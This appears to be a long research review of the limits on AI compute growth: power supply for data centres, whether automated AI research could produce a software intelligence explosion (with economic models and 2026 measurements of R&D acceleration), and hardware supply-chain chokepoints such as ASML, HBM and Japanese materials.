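The host of the Patel interview put the cost of renting a gigawatt of compute for a year at $10 billion to $13 billion, and Patel used about $10 billion. Electricity therefore makes up 5% to 6% of the rent, and doubling its price would add another 5% to 6%. These rents are per gigawatt of IT power, and Patel adds 20% to 30% for the power used by the rest of the site. This raises the electricity bill to between $0.74 billion and $0.80 billion, or 6% to 8% of the rent. Patel similarly estimated that doubling the electricity price would raise the cost of owning and running an H100 over five years from about $1.40 an hour to $1.50, or by 7%.

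Delay costs developers much more than electricity does. A gigawatt that rents for $10 billion a year brings in about $830 million a month, so a developer that already has its chips would gain by paying double for electricity for a year if that let it open one month sooner. Developers are therefore willing to pay a lot for power, but money alone doesn't move a project up a grid queue that runs in order of arrival. The shortage shows up mainly as waiting time, which CSIS's paper on electricity supply measures as "speed-to-power". Works in Progress proposes that grid operators auction places in a faster queue, so that the most valuable projects go first.

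### Ways round the queue

Some developers build their own power stations. In 2024 the grid could reportedly supply only 8 MW to the data centre that xAI, Musk's AI company, was opening in Memphis. The company installed gas turbines on the site, and Ostrovsky reports that it brought 140 MW of data-centre capacity into operation in 122 days. The turbines' capacity eventually reached 422 MW.

Patel expects about half of the capacity that developers add by the end of the decade to use on-site generation. He argues that the long wait for combined-cycle turbines matters less than it seems, because buyers can use converted aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Nebius, for example, runs ship engines at a data centre it operates for Microsoft in New Jersey. SemiAnalysis tracks more than 16 manufacturers of gas-fuelled generating equipment, with data-centre orders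 totalling hundreds of gigawatts. Orders are weaker evidence of usable power than working plants are. The Information reports that a planned off-grid site at Homer City, Pennsylvania, could run 4.4 GW of AI computing, but describes it as only a prospect.

The extra cost of alternatives to combined-cycle plants is tolerable. A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel thinks developers could pay up to $3,500 per kilowatt for the alternatives. The difference is $2 billion per gigawatt, or 4% of the $50 billion that Nvidia's chief executive says a gigawatt of compute can cost.

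Pollution is a harder problem. Ostrovsky cites University of Tennessee researchers who found that nitrogen dioxide, a gas that can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked in neighbourhoods near the Memphis site after xAI installed its turbines. On-site generation avoids the grid queue but needs air permits, which were among the approvals Texas froze in September.

Flexible connections are cleaner and use equipment that already exists. Utilities build grids for the few hours a year when demand peaks. Patel estimates that covering those hours with batteries or rarely used power stations would free about 20% of American grid capacity, or 200 GW, although he concedes that the regulation is not easy. Data centres could also use less power at those times. Ostrovsky reports that cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, the equivalent of shutting down fully for 22 hours, could free 76 GW of grid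 capacity. That would power about three years of new data centres at the rate of construction Patel expected for 2026. But Ostrovsky points out that data centres would already do this if it were easy, since training in particular needs steady power.

Incentives also affect how quickly power stations connect to the grid. Texas connects them before the utility has finished upgrading the surrounding grid, on condition that they switch off when lines are full. Every organised American grid offers a similar arrangement, but developers choose the slower guaranteed service for 87% of the capacity they ask to connect, because plants with the faster connection lose the payments grid operators make for being available at peak times.

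Developers can also place data centres next to existing power stations. In December 2025 the federal energy regulator ordered PJM to rewrite its rules to allow this, possibly without new transmission lines, according to Latitude Media's *The great electron race*.

These workarounds are the main argument against treating power as the limit. Ho, Edelman and two colleagues at Epoch AI question the common view in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025), and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes power as less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky, also writing for Epoch AI, expects that the United States will probably keep up with demand, because companies that can pay for chips can pay for power.

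Chip design also affects whether power or chip supply is the limit. S&P Global reports Nvidia's claim that its Rubin platform does ten times as much work per watt as Blackwell. If so, a site limited by power could get far more compute from the same connection. But a Rubin GPU draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, about twice as much as a Blackwell GPU. While chip supply is the limit, the industry will install as many GPUs as it can get, so demand for power will rise with the draw of each GPU.

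### Late projects and idle chips

NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data centres planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellations, and blames shortages of power equipment. Patel expected about 20 GW of new American computing capacity that year, so the two figures probably cover different projects. The NYU DRI figure combines projects that open a few months late with those that never open. Some of these may have been speculative from the start, like much of the Texas queue.

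OpenAI's Stargate programme shows the gap between planned and operating data centres. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that 0.3 GW was operating in Abilene and that construction was under way at six more American sites. It projected that the programme would reach more than 9 GW by 2029.

If power were the main national bottleneck, finished chips would be piling up in storage. Companies don't publish how many chips are waiting for power, so the evidence is indirect. In March 2026 Patel said construction delays had made several providers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, late with some capacity. Microsoft later cut its 2026 spending plan, citing late deliveries from outside suppliers. So some chips were probably waiting for buildings. Not all such delays involve electricity, because some cloud companies take six months just to install their GPUs and get them working, while others take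 far less.

Rents for existing machines are high. Patel had seen AI laboratories pay as much as $2.40 an hour for H100s on contracts of two to three years, compared with perhaps $2 on an earlier five-year contract. High rents show that working compute is scarce, but a shortage of either chips or powered buildings would raise them. Patel, whose firm tracks both, ranked chips as the biggest bottleneck.

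### The largest sites

The growth of the largest data centres is good evidence that determined companies can get power. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since 2024 and has passed between several owners.

| Date | Record holder | Computing power (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
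| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| July 2026, projected | Colossus 2 (xAI) | 1.1 million |
| January 2028, projected | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million |

In November 2026 Epoch AI described Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the world's largest AI data centre. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 5 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, but Epoch projects 3.7 million for Hyperion. Growth may therefore be slowing, although a site that Epoch doesn't yet track could be larger.

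EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the power industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI, forecasts the power that a single training run will need. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. Better chips and longer runs both reduce the power this requires:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in chip efficiency × growth in run length)

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and run length 1.15-fold, the power drawn by the largest runs grows about 2.8-fold a year. The forecast range is 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold. The largest runs drew a little over 100 MW in 2025, and growth at those rates until 2030 would bring them to between 4 and 16 GW.

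The range is wide partly because nobody knows how developers will respond to limits on run length. Training runs used to lengthen by 26% to 50% a year, but many already last more than 100 days, and developers don't want to wait much longer for results. They could use more chips at once, which would need more power, or accept slower growth in compute. The forecast also doesn't model in detail whether anyone could supply the power, and Epoch AI says that growth near the upper end may not be feasible. The lower end is in line with existing plans for sites of several gigawatts, and close to the 6 GW that Epoch AI calculated in 2024 for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

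The largest American power station has a capacity of about 7 GW, so a training run that needed much more power than that would require several stations. Developers could also divide a run between sites. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, and in 2025 Epoch AI worked through an example of a 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI expected developers to build sites of several gigawatts before resorting to this.

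Estimates of total demand vary at least as much. Anthropic expected the American AI industry to need at least 50 GW by 2028. EPRI and Epoch AI considered more than 50 GW plausible by 2030, while Ostrovsky writes that demand could reach 100 GW by then if current trends continue.

### American and Chinese power

China adds generating capacity far faster than the United States. In 2023, China added 355 GW and the United States added 29 GW, according to figures from the energy think tank Ember that the technology writer Azeem Azhar cites. For 2025, TechTrenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, a blog post that relays official figures, reports 434 GW of new wind and solar power in China and 53 GW of new large-scale generation and storage in the United States.

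These totals overstate the difference in usable electricity, because solar panels and wind turbines rarely run at full capacity. If solar panels average 15% of their rated output and wind turbines 25%, China's 434 GW would deliver about 77 GW on average. Much of that goes to factories, homes and vehicles, but the total is still more than the 50 GW that Anthropic thought the whole American AI industry would need by 2028. China is also adding power that doesn't depend on the weather, and had nearly 40 nuclear reactors under construction in 2025.

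The difference affects how developers plan. The technology analyst Rui Ma toured China's AI hubs in 2025 and wrote that people there took the availability of energy for granted (Fortune, 2025). American developers, by contrast, put down deposits on turbines years ahead.

Plentiful electricity has not given China more AI compute. In May 2025, almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. China has the power but not enough good chips, which is strong evidence against the claim that power limits AI progress everywhere. Azhar argues that the power surplus would matter if Chinese firms obtained competitive chips, because they could then quickly power very large training sites.

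## Could AI that does its own research get round a shortage of compute?

A developer that can't get more chips can still look for software that gets more out of the ones it has. Good researchers are scarce, but a company with an AI system able to do their job could run many copies of it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that the compute needed to train a leading model is enough to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, each producing about ten words a second. As the copies improved the software, the same chips could run more copies or more capable ones, which would improve the software faster still. If progress kept accelerating without additional hardware, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

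The main objection is that AI researchers would still need chips to run experiments. A million of them sharing one company's data centres would each get very little compute. The dispute is about how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

### A ceiling on what labour can add

Economists describe trade-offs like this with a production function, a formula for the output that a combination of inputs yields. The one at the centre of this debate is:

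Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for research and L is research labour from people or AI systems. Today's value of each is set to 1. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute, and ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is zero, the elasticity is 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^α × L^(1−α).

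Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If ρ is below zero, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, leaving only the compute term, so Y cannot exceed α^(1/ρ). With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. Software could then improve at most 32 times as fast as today, however many researchers a company added. If ρ is zero or above, there is no ceiling.

| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 10× the labour | Pace with 1,000× the labour | Ceiling, α = 0.5 | Ceiling, α = 2/3 |
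|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× | 1.5× |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3× | 3.8× | 4× | 2.3× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.7× | 2.8× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× | 7.6× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0× | 18× | 1,024× | 58× |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2× | 32× | None | None |

The two middle columns use α = 0.5. With ten times the labour, every value of ρ from −0.5 to 0 gives a speed-up of between two and just over three times, so we may learn little about the maximum speed-up from the first few years of automated research.

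The ceiling also depends heavily on the weight α. If a company divides its money efficiently, α equals compute's share of its research spending. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts that share at about two thirds for OpenAI. At that weight, the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to less than 8.

Economists' estimates of ρ for the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier cited an elasticity of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. They argued that if AI research were similar, a software explosion would die out before improving efficiency tenfold.

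### Evidence from four laboratories

AI research may not resemble manufacturing, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If compute and researchers can easily replace each other, a company will switch strongly towards whichever becomes cheaper. Assuming that companies keep their costs as low as possible, this gives:

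ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H is staff, w is the wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity. They fitted the equation to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies increased their compute per employee by an even larger proportion. The estimated elasticity is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would mean there is no ceiling.

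They then redefined the compute input as the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, which researchers may need because small tests can mislead. As the largest runs have grown, each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, although each FLOP has become cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as one would expect if they couldn't do without these experiments. With this definition, the estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

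Random error is unlikely to explain the gap. Whitfill and Wu also calculated larger standard errors by simulation, 0.66 and 0.42, but even with these, the 95% interval for the first estimate stays above 1.2 and the interval for the second stays below 0.8. The answer depends on whether researchers need FLOP or near-frontier experiments, and the data don't show which.

The data are also weak, most importantly on research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for it, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second specification, this means assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Epoch AI later estimated almost the opposite ratio for OpenAI that year, with about a tenth of research and development compute going to final training runs. Getting a constant ratio wrong would not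 affect the estimated elasticities, but a ratio that changed over time could badly distort them. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between their two answers.

### Reasons to expect a weak limit

In the Forethought note, Tom Davidson argues that compute will probably limit AI research much less than the economic estimates suggest. Those estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automated research could increase labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

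Estimates of ρ also tend to be closer to zero over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms eventually invent ways of working that suit their new mix of inputs. That takes human organisations years, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks. They would need only one approach to work, which might be running smaller tests, stopping failing ones early, or working on improvements that need little compute, such as better tools and instructions for existing models.

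Davidson also finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, assuming α = 0.5. If α is two thirds, a thirtyfold ceiling requires a ρ of about −0.12, so the same judgment would support a narrower range.

He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone will increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year. That is about ten years of progress if efficiency has been growing threefold a year, or five years if it has been growing tenfold.

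He also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, researchers can run twice as many tests on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu point out that the method improves the largest training runs by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run doesn't change. Davidson replies that this number has fallen over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, but that algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is good evidence that researchers don't need a fixed number of near-frontier experiments.

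It is weaker evidence about a world in which compute stops growing, because some algorithmic gains appeared only as training runs got larger, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Epoch AI's review of efficiency estimates notes that the existing models of a software explosion leave this effect out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate it with an extreme case:

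capability = min(A, T) × T

In this model, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, after which capability stays at T² until the company gets more compute. But researchers may have found algorithms that need large runs because they expected runs to grow. If they knew their compute was fixed, they would look for a different kind.

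Josephson says in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that a crux of the debate is whether improvements transfer reliably from small models to large ones. If they do, AI researchers could do most of their work on small models. Epoch's review expects strong compute bottlenecks, but its author gives a 15% chance to the same 100,000-fold gain in a year, which is within Davidson's range.

Time may also be a limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that some steps must wait for others to finish. A training run is a sequence of calculations, and researchers have to see one result before they can plan the next test. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but shortening any one experiment would take faster chips or better methods. A huge number of AI researchers would also duplicate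 one another's work without ways to coordinate. Progress could still explode as the usual models predict if coordination methods improve as quickly as the number of researchers grows, but if they improve more slowly, the explosion could take longer or never start.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Even without a ceiling, progress accelerates only if AI researchers multiply faster than new ideas become harder to find. Eth and Davidson explain this with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so that the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the number of papers needed grows by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Efficiency would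 then, in theory, become infinite after eight months, but in reality progress would accelerate until it reached a physical limit.

The number that separates the two cases is r, the returns to research effort:

r = doublings of software efficiency per doubling of cumulative research effort

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4 for computer vision, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson adjusted for gains that efficiency figures miss and got a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because all the evidence comes from years when researchers had more compute each year.

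Ho and Whitfill make a similar correction with the Cobb-Douglas function. If s is compute's share of research input and each g is a logarithmic growth rate, then with compute held fixed:

r = (1 − s) × g(software) ÷ (s × g(compute) + (1 − s) × g(staff))

They used OpenAI's figures, which show compute spending growing about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. If s is two thirds and software improves threefold a year, r is about 0.3, far too low for an explosion.

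Both inputs to this calculation are in doubt. Epoch's review prefers tenfold a year for software progress. And AI researchers have said in interviews that they would progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, according to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In the Cobb-Douglas function that implies a compute share of only 0.22, because 0.1^0.22 is about 0.6. Putting these alternatives into the same formula gives:

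| Compute's share of research input | Software improves 3× a year | Software improves 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67, from OpenAI's spending | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.22, from researchers' judgement | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Only the most favourable combination leads to an intelligence explosion. The researchers were guessing about a situation they had never experienced, and the spending share is reliable only if companies know how useful their experiments are.

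That second Forethought paper, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, is more optimistic about returns. Their median r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, partly because they allow for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. They estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of overall AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. But they assume an elasticity of exactly 1, so compute puts no ceiling on progress in their model.

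If the elasticity is below 1, r above 1 isn't enough for an explosion. Whitfill and Wu show that new ideas would have to become *easier* to find as algorithms improve. They consider this fairly implausible, and it would mean that human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves.

### What the laboratories measured in 2026

By 2026 AI systems were doing enough research for companies to measure their contribution. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of these measures. Anthropic reported that its engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a test of research decisions, its Claude Mythos Preview model outperformed human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute running AI coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months.

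None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. Engineers can add eight times as much code without learning eight times as much. The 100-fold increase started from a small base that OpenAI didn't disclose. That increase does show that AI labour takes compute, so if a company runs more AI researchers on a fixed number of chips, it has fewer left for their experiments.

To judge whether the feedback loop was strong enough to sustain itself, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale based on Ho and colleagues' method of combining benchmarks. Their condition is:

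return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

A model gains 6.5 points when its effective training compute rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. Software efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year, so the return to research is about 1. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as productively with AI. That is 9% a point, which is too low.

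Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and a lower figure would strengthen their conclusion. But the threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of software progress used to calculate it. If software progress were tenfold a year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the observed 9%. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

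In September 2026 Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came close to the opposite conclusion. METR had access to internal data and staff for 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

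The two findings are closer than they sound, since 1.9 is just short of a doubling. METR also counted unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. thezvi's newsletter article *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) notes that the public models alone could still fit a single jump followed by the old pace. It also reports that Anthropic estimated in September, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

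In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. Even if these estimates are far too high, they suggest that the effect is growing quickly. A doubling of productivity would meet the 15% threshold if the newer model were less than five points ahead of the older one. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that gains on human tasks overstate gains in research, because research needs more than labour.

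METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether compute limits automated research, but it has two weaknesses. Anthropic's compute was growing quickly throughout, with spending up about fourfold a year, so the company never had to substitute labour for chips. A twofold speed-up is also too small to tell the theories apart, since it is compatible with both a maximum of four and no maximum in the table of ceilings.

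Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

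### Better chips, or more of them

AI could also relax the limit by improving the hardware. Historically, added research effort has improved chips much more than software. Eth and Davidson cite estimates that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, and about five times for GPUs between 2006 and 2022, although they think these figures may be somewhat too high. Faster chips would also shorten the sequential steps that worry Trammell.

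But a better design helps only once factories have turned it into chips, which takes months even on existing production lines, and it doesn't improve chips already installed. Suppose that AI produced a design with twice the computing power per wafer and that factories made nothing else for a year. If buyers started the year with 15 million H100-equivalents and would otherwise have added 25 million, they would end it with 65 million instead of 40 million. That gain of about 60% would be valuable but far smaller than the changes in a software explosion.

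Building more chips would take longer. AI might raise yields or speed up the design of factories and machines, but clean rooms, new memory plants and EUV machines take years to build and install. Much of that time goes into physical work, which people or robots would still have to do even if AI planned it perfectly.

A single company has a quicker route through money. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more compute, which makes better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is already operating, and in their model it adds to the research loop. With their figures, the research loop has a strength of about 0.6 (9% × 6.5), where 1 would sustain acceleration. By their formula, the money loop could supply the other 0.4 if each index point raised a company's spending on compute by about 6%.

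That calculation assumes that twice the money buys twice the compute. One company can do this by outbidding others, as Anthropic has tried to do, but when factories are full, extra spending by the whole industry would mostly raise prices until new capacity opened. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the economic loops to work more slowly than the research loop.

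## Which suppliers and countries could stop the flow of AI hardware?

Shortages of wafers, memory and power slow the growth of compute, but a firm or government that controls a stage of production could also cut customers off on purpose. Governments have tried this several times since 2023, so there is now some evidence of how much damage it does.

### How a hub gives a government power

In *Weaponised interdependence*, an influential account of this kind of power, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that most networks end up with a few hubs that everyone else needs. This happens because newcomers tend to join the hub with the most connections, and large suppliers often have lower costs. Companies build these hubs to save money, and governments can later use them for other purposes. Earlier scholars had expected trade to make states depend on one another more evenly, so that none could gain much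 by breaking it off.

One of their two main cases is SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment instructions. A group of European and American banks set it up in the 1970s, partly to avoid depending on a rival system owned by a single American bank. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

A government that controls a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the government needs physical or legal authority over the hub, and laws and agencies that can give the hub's owner orders. The United States had authority over the largest internet companies but no institutions for making them cut off other countries, so it used the companies only for surveillance. The European Union had SWIFT on its own territory, near Brussels, but no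 equivalent of the American Treasury's sanctions office, so it could act only when its member states agreed unanimously. If the hubs are in several countries, those countries' governments have to act together.

The theory doesn't apply to markets with many sellers. Farrell and Newman give oil as an example, because no single point controls its supply.

Hardware differs from money and data because buyers can store it. A chipmaker can stockpile chemicals and keeps the machines it has already bought, whereas a bank can't stockpile payment messages. Whether a cut-off succeeds also depends on its aim. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the practice as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, so by that definition a cut-off can succeed without closing a factory.

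### Four tests for a chokepoint

For a physical product, the danger depends on four things:

- how much of the supply one firm or country provides
- how long buyers would need to bring another source into use
- how long they could carry on with the stocks they hold
- whether a government can order the supplier to stop

Stocks last longer when buyers lose only part of their supply:

weeks before production falls = weeks of stock ÷ share of supply lost

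A chipmaker that has eight weeks of a gas in stock and loses 30% of its deliveries can run normally for about 27 weeks. If it loses 88%, that falls to about nine weeks. Production falls only if finding a new source takes longer than the stock lasts, and chipmakers can gain time by recycling the gas or outbidding other industries for it.

If a manufacturer can't buy new machines, it can keep running its old ones for as long as it can get spare parts and repairs. A cut-off therefore stops expansion first and reduces output later.

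### Machines, software and memory

ASML's EUV lithography machines are the clearest chokepoint. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) notes that only ASML has built commercial ones. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers. ASML also dominates the older generation of machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Canon and Nikon also make DUV machines, but ASML has 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV, the most precise kind, which focuses the light through a layer of water.

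Replacing ASML's EUV machines would take a long time. ASML shipped its first ones in 2006, and commercial chip production with them began only in 2019. The machines already in factories would keep printing chips. But at Patel's ratio of 3.5 machines per gigawatt, losing one year's deliveries of about 70 machines would reduce later capacity by up to 20 GW of AI chips a year.

Governments can and do restrict ASML's exports. According to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*, the company needs export licences under Dutch, American and other laws for its EUV machines and some DUV models. American rules also limit the support that Americans may give to advanced Chinese factories, so a government can restrict servicing as well as sales. Several governments share control of this hub, as in Farrell and Newman's cases with several jurisdictions. The Netherlands issues the licences, but American pressure in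 2019 led it to block the sale of an EUV machine to China.

ASML in turn depends on the German optics company Zeiss, which is the only supplier of the lenses and mirrors in ASML's machines, according to a commentary on longform.social. The commentary quotes ASML's warning that if Zeiss could not maintain or expand capacity, ASML "would be materially unable to conduct its business". Zeiss scores as high as ASML on share and replacement time, but Germany has little reason to stop deliveries to the Netherlands, a fellow member of the European Union, so an accident at a Zeiss plant is a more plausible danger than a German export ban.

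Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the American-based software arm of Siemens sell most of the software used to design advanced chips. Customers use it under licences that expire, so they can't stockpile much. The US government stopped sales to China for several weeks in 2025. Chinese firms sell alternatives for parts of the work, but a full replacement at the most advanced nodes would probably take years. A cut-off would stop new designs but wouldn't affect chips already in production.

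The main suppliers of HBM are SK Hynix and Samsung, which are South Korean, and Micron, which is American. All three are sold out, so if one stopped shipping, the other two could not fill the gap until their new factories opened. Buyers can stockpile HBM if they see a cut-off coming, as Chinese companies did in late 2024. South Korea could in principle withhold most of the world's supply, but it would lose one of its most valuable exports.

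### Materials from Japan

A finished AI chip sits on a substrate, a small circuit board with many thin layers. The Japanese company Ajinomoto makes the film that insulates these layers and reportedly has about 95% of the market. Glass cloth stiffens the substrate so that it doesn't warp as the chip heats up, and another Japanese company, Nittobo, makes most of the grade that advanced chip packages need. Japanese companies also make most advanced photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that lithography machines print patterns on.

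These materials cost little compared with a finished chip, but manufacturers test a new one for months before using it in production. Replacing a supplier would probably take a year or more. Photoresists also deteriorate in storage, which limits stocks. The danger also depends on how fast smaller rivals could expand, which market share doesn't measure.

The Japanese government could restrict exports from all of these suppliers through licensing. In 2019 it tightened licensing of photoresists and two other chipmaking materials for South Korea, and it restored normal treatment in 2023. South Korean chipmakers kept producing throughout. A ban would be more severe than slower licensing, so this precedent is only partly reassuring.

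### Gases, metals and transformers

Helium cools wafers and EUV machines, and Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* describes it as having no viable substitute in chipmaking. Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres in 2025. Its government could block exports because the state-owned QatarEnergy runs the industry. Other states could also block the helium that leaves Qatar by ship, all of which passes through the Strait of Hormuz.

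China has strong control over the supply of several metals, including gallium and germanium. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to American government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), and is the leading producer of germanium. Manufacturers use gallium compounds in power electronics and radio chips, and germanium in optical fibre and some semiconductors. The logic dies of AI chips are made of silicon, so cutting off these metals would affect the surrounding power supplies and optical links more than the dies.

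China accounts for 91% of the refining of rare earths, the metals in the strongest magnets, and 94% of magnet production, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). Magnets move the parts of chipmaking machines, hard drives and cooling fans, so here too a cutoff would affect AI indirectly.

The United States imports most of its large power transformers, and long waits for them delay new data centres. But no single government could cut off the supply, because Mexico, South Korea, China and several European countries all export them.

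| Input | Who controls it | Time to replace | Stocks | Government able to direct it | Effect of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | More than 10 years | 250 to 300 machines in use | Netherlands, with the United States | Growth stops, then output falls |
| EUV optics | Zeiss, sole supplier to ASML | Many years | Probably months | Germany, with little motive | Growth stops |
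| Design software | Three firms, most sales | Years | Very small | United States | New designs stop |
| HBM | Three firms, all sales | 2 to 3 years while sold out | Small, unless buyers are warned | South Korea, United States | Output falls quickly |
| Insulating film | Ajinomoto, reportedly 95% | Probably over a year | Probably months | Japan | Output falls |
| Glass cloth | Nittobo, most of the advanced grade | Probably over a year | Probably months | Japan | Output falls |
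| Photoresists | Japanese firms, most of the market | Probably over a year | Months at most | Japan | Output falls |
| Helium | Qatar, about a third | Months to reroute, years to rebuild | Weeks | Qatar, or whoever closes the strait | Prices rise |
| Gallium and germanium | China, 99% of gallium | Years | Vary by buyer | China | Prices rise, some parts run short |
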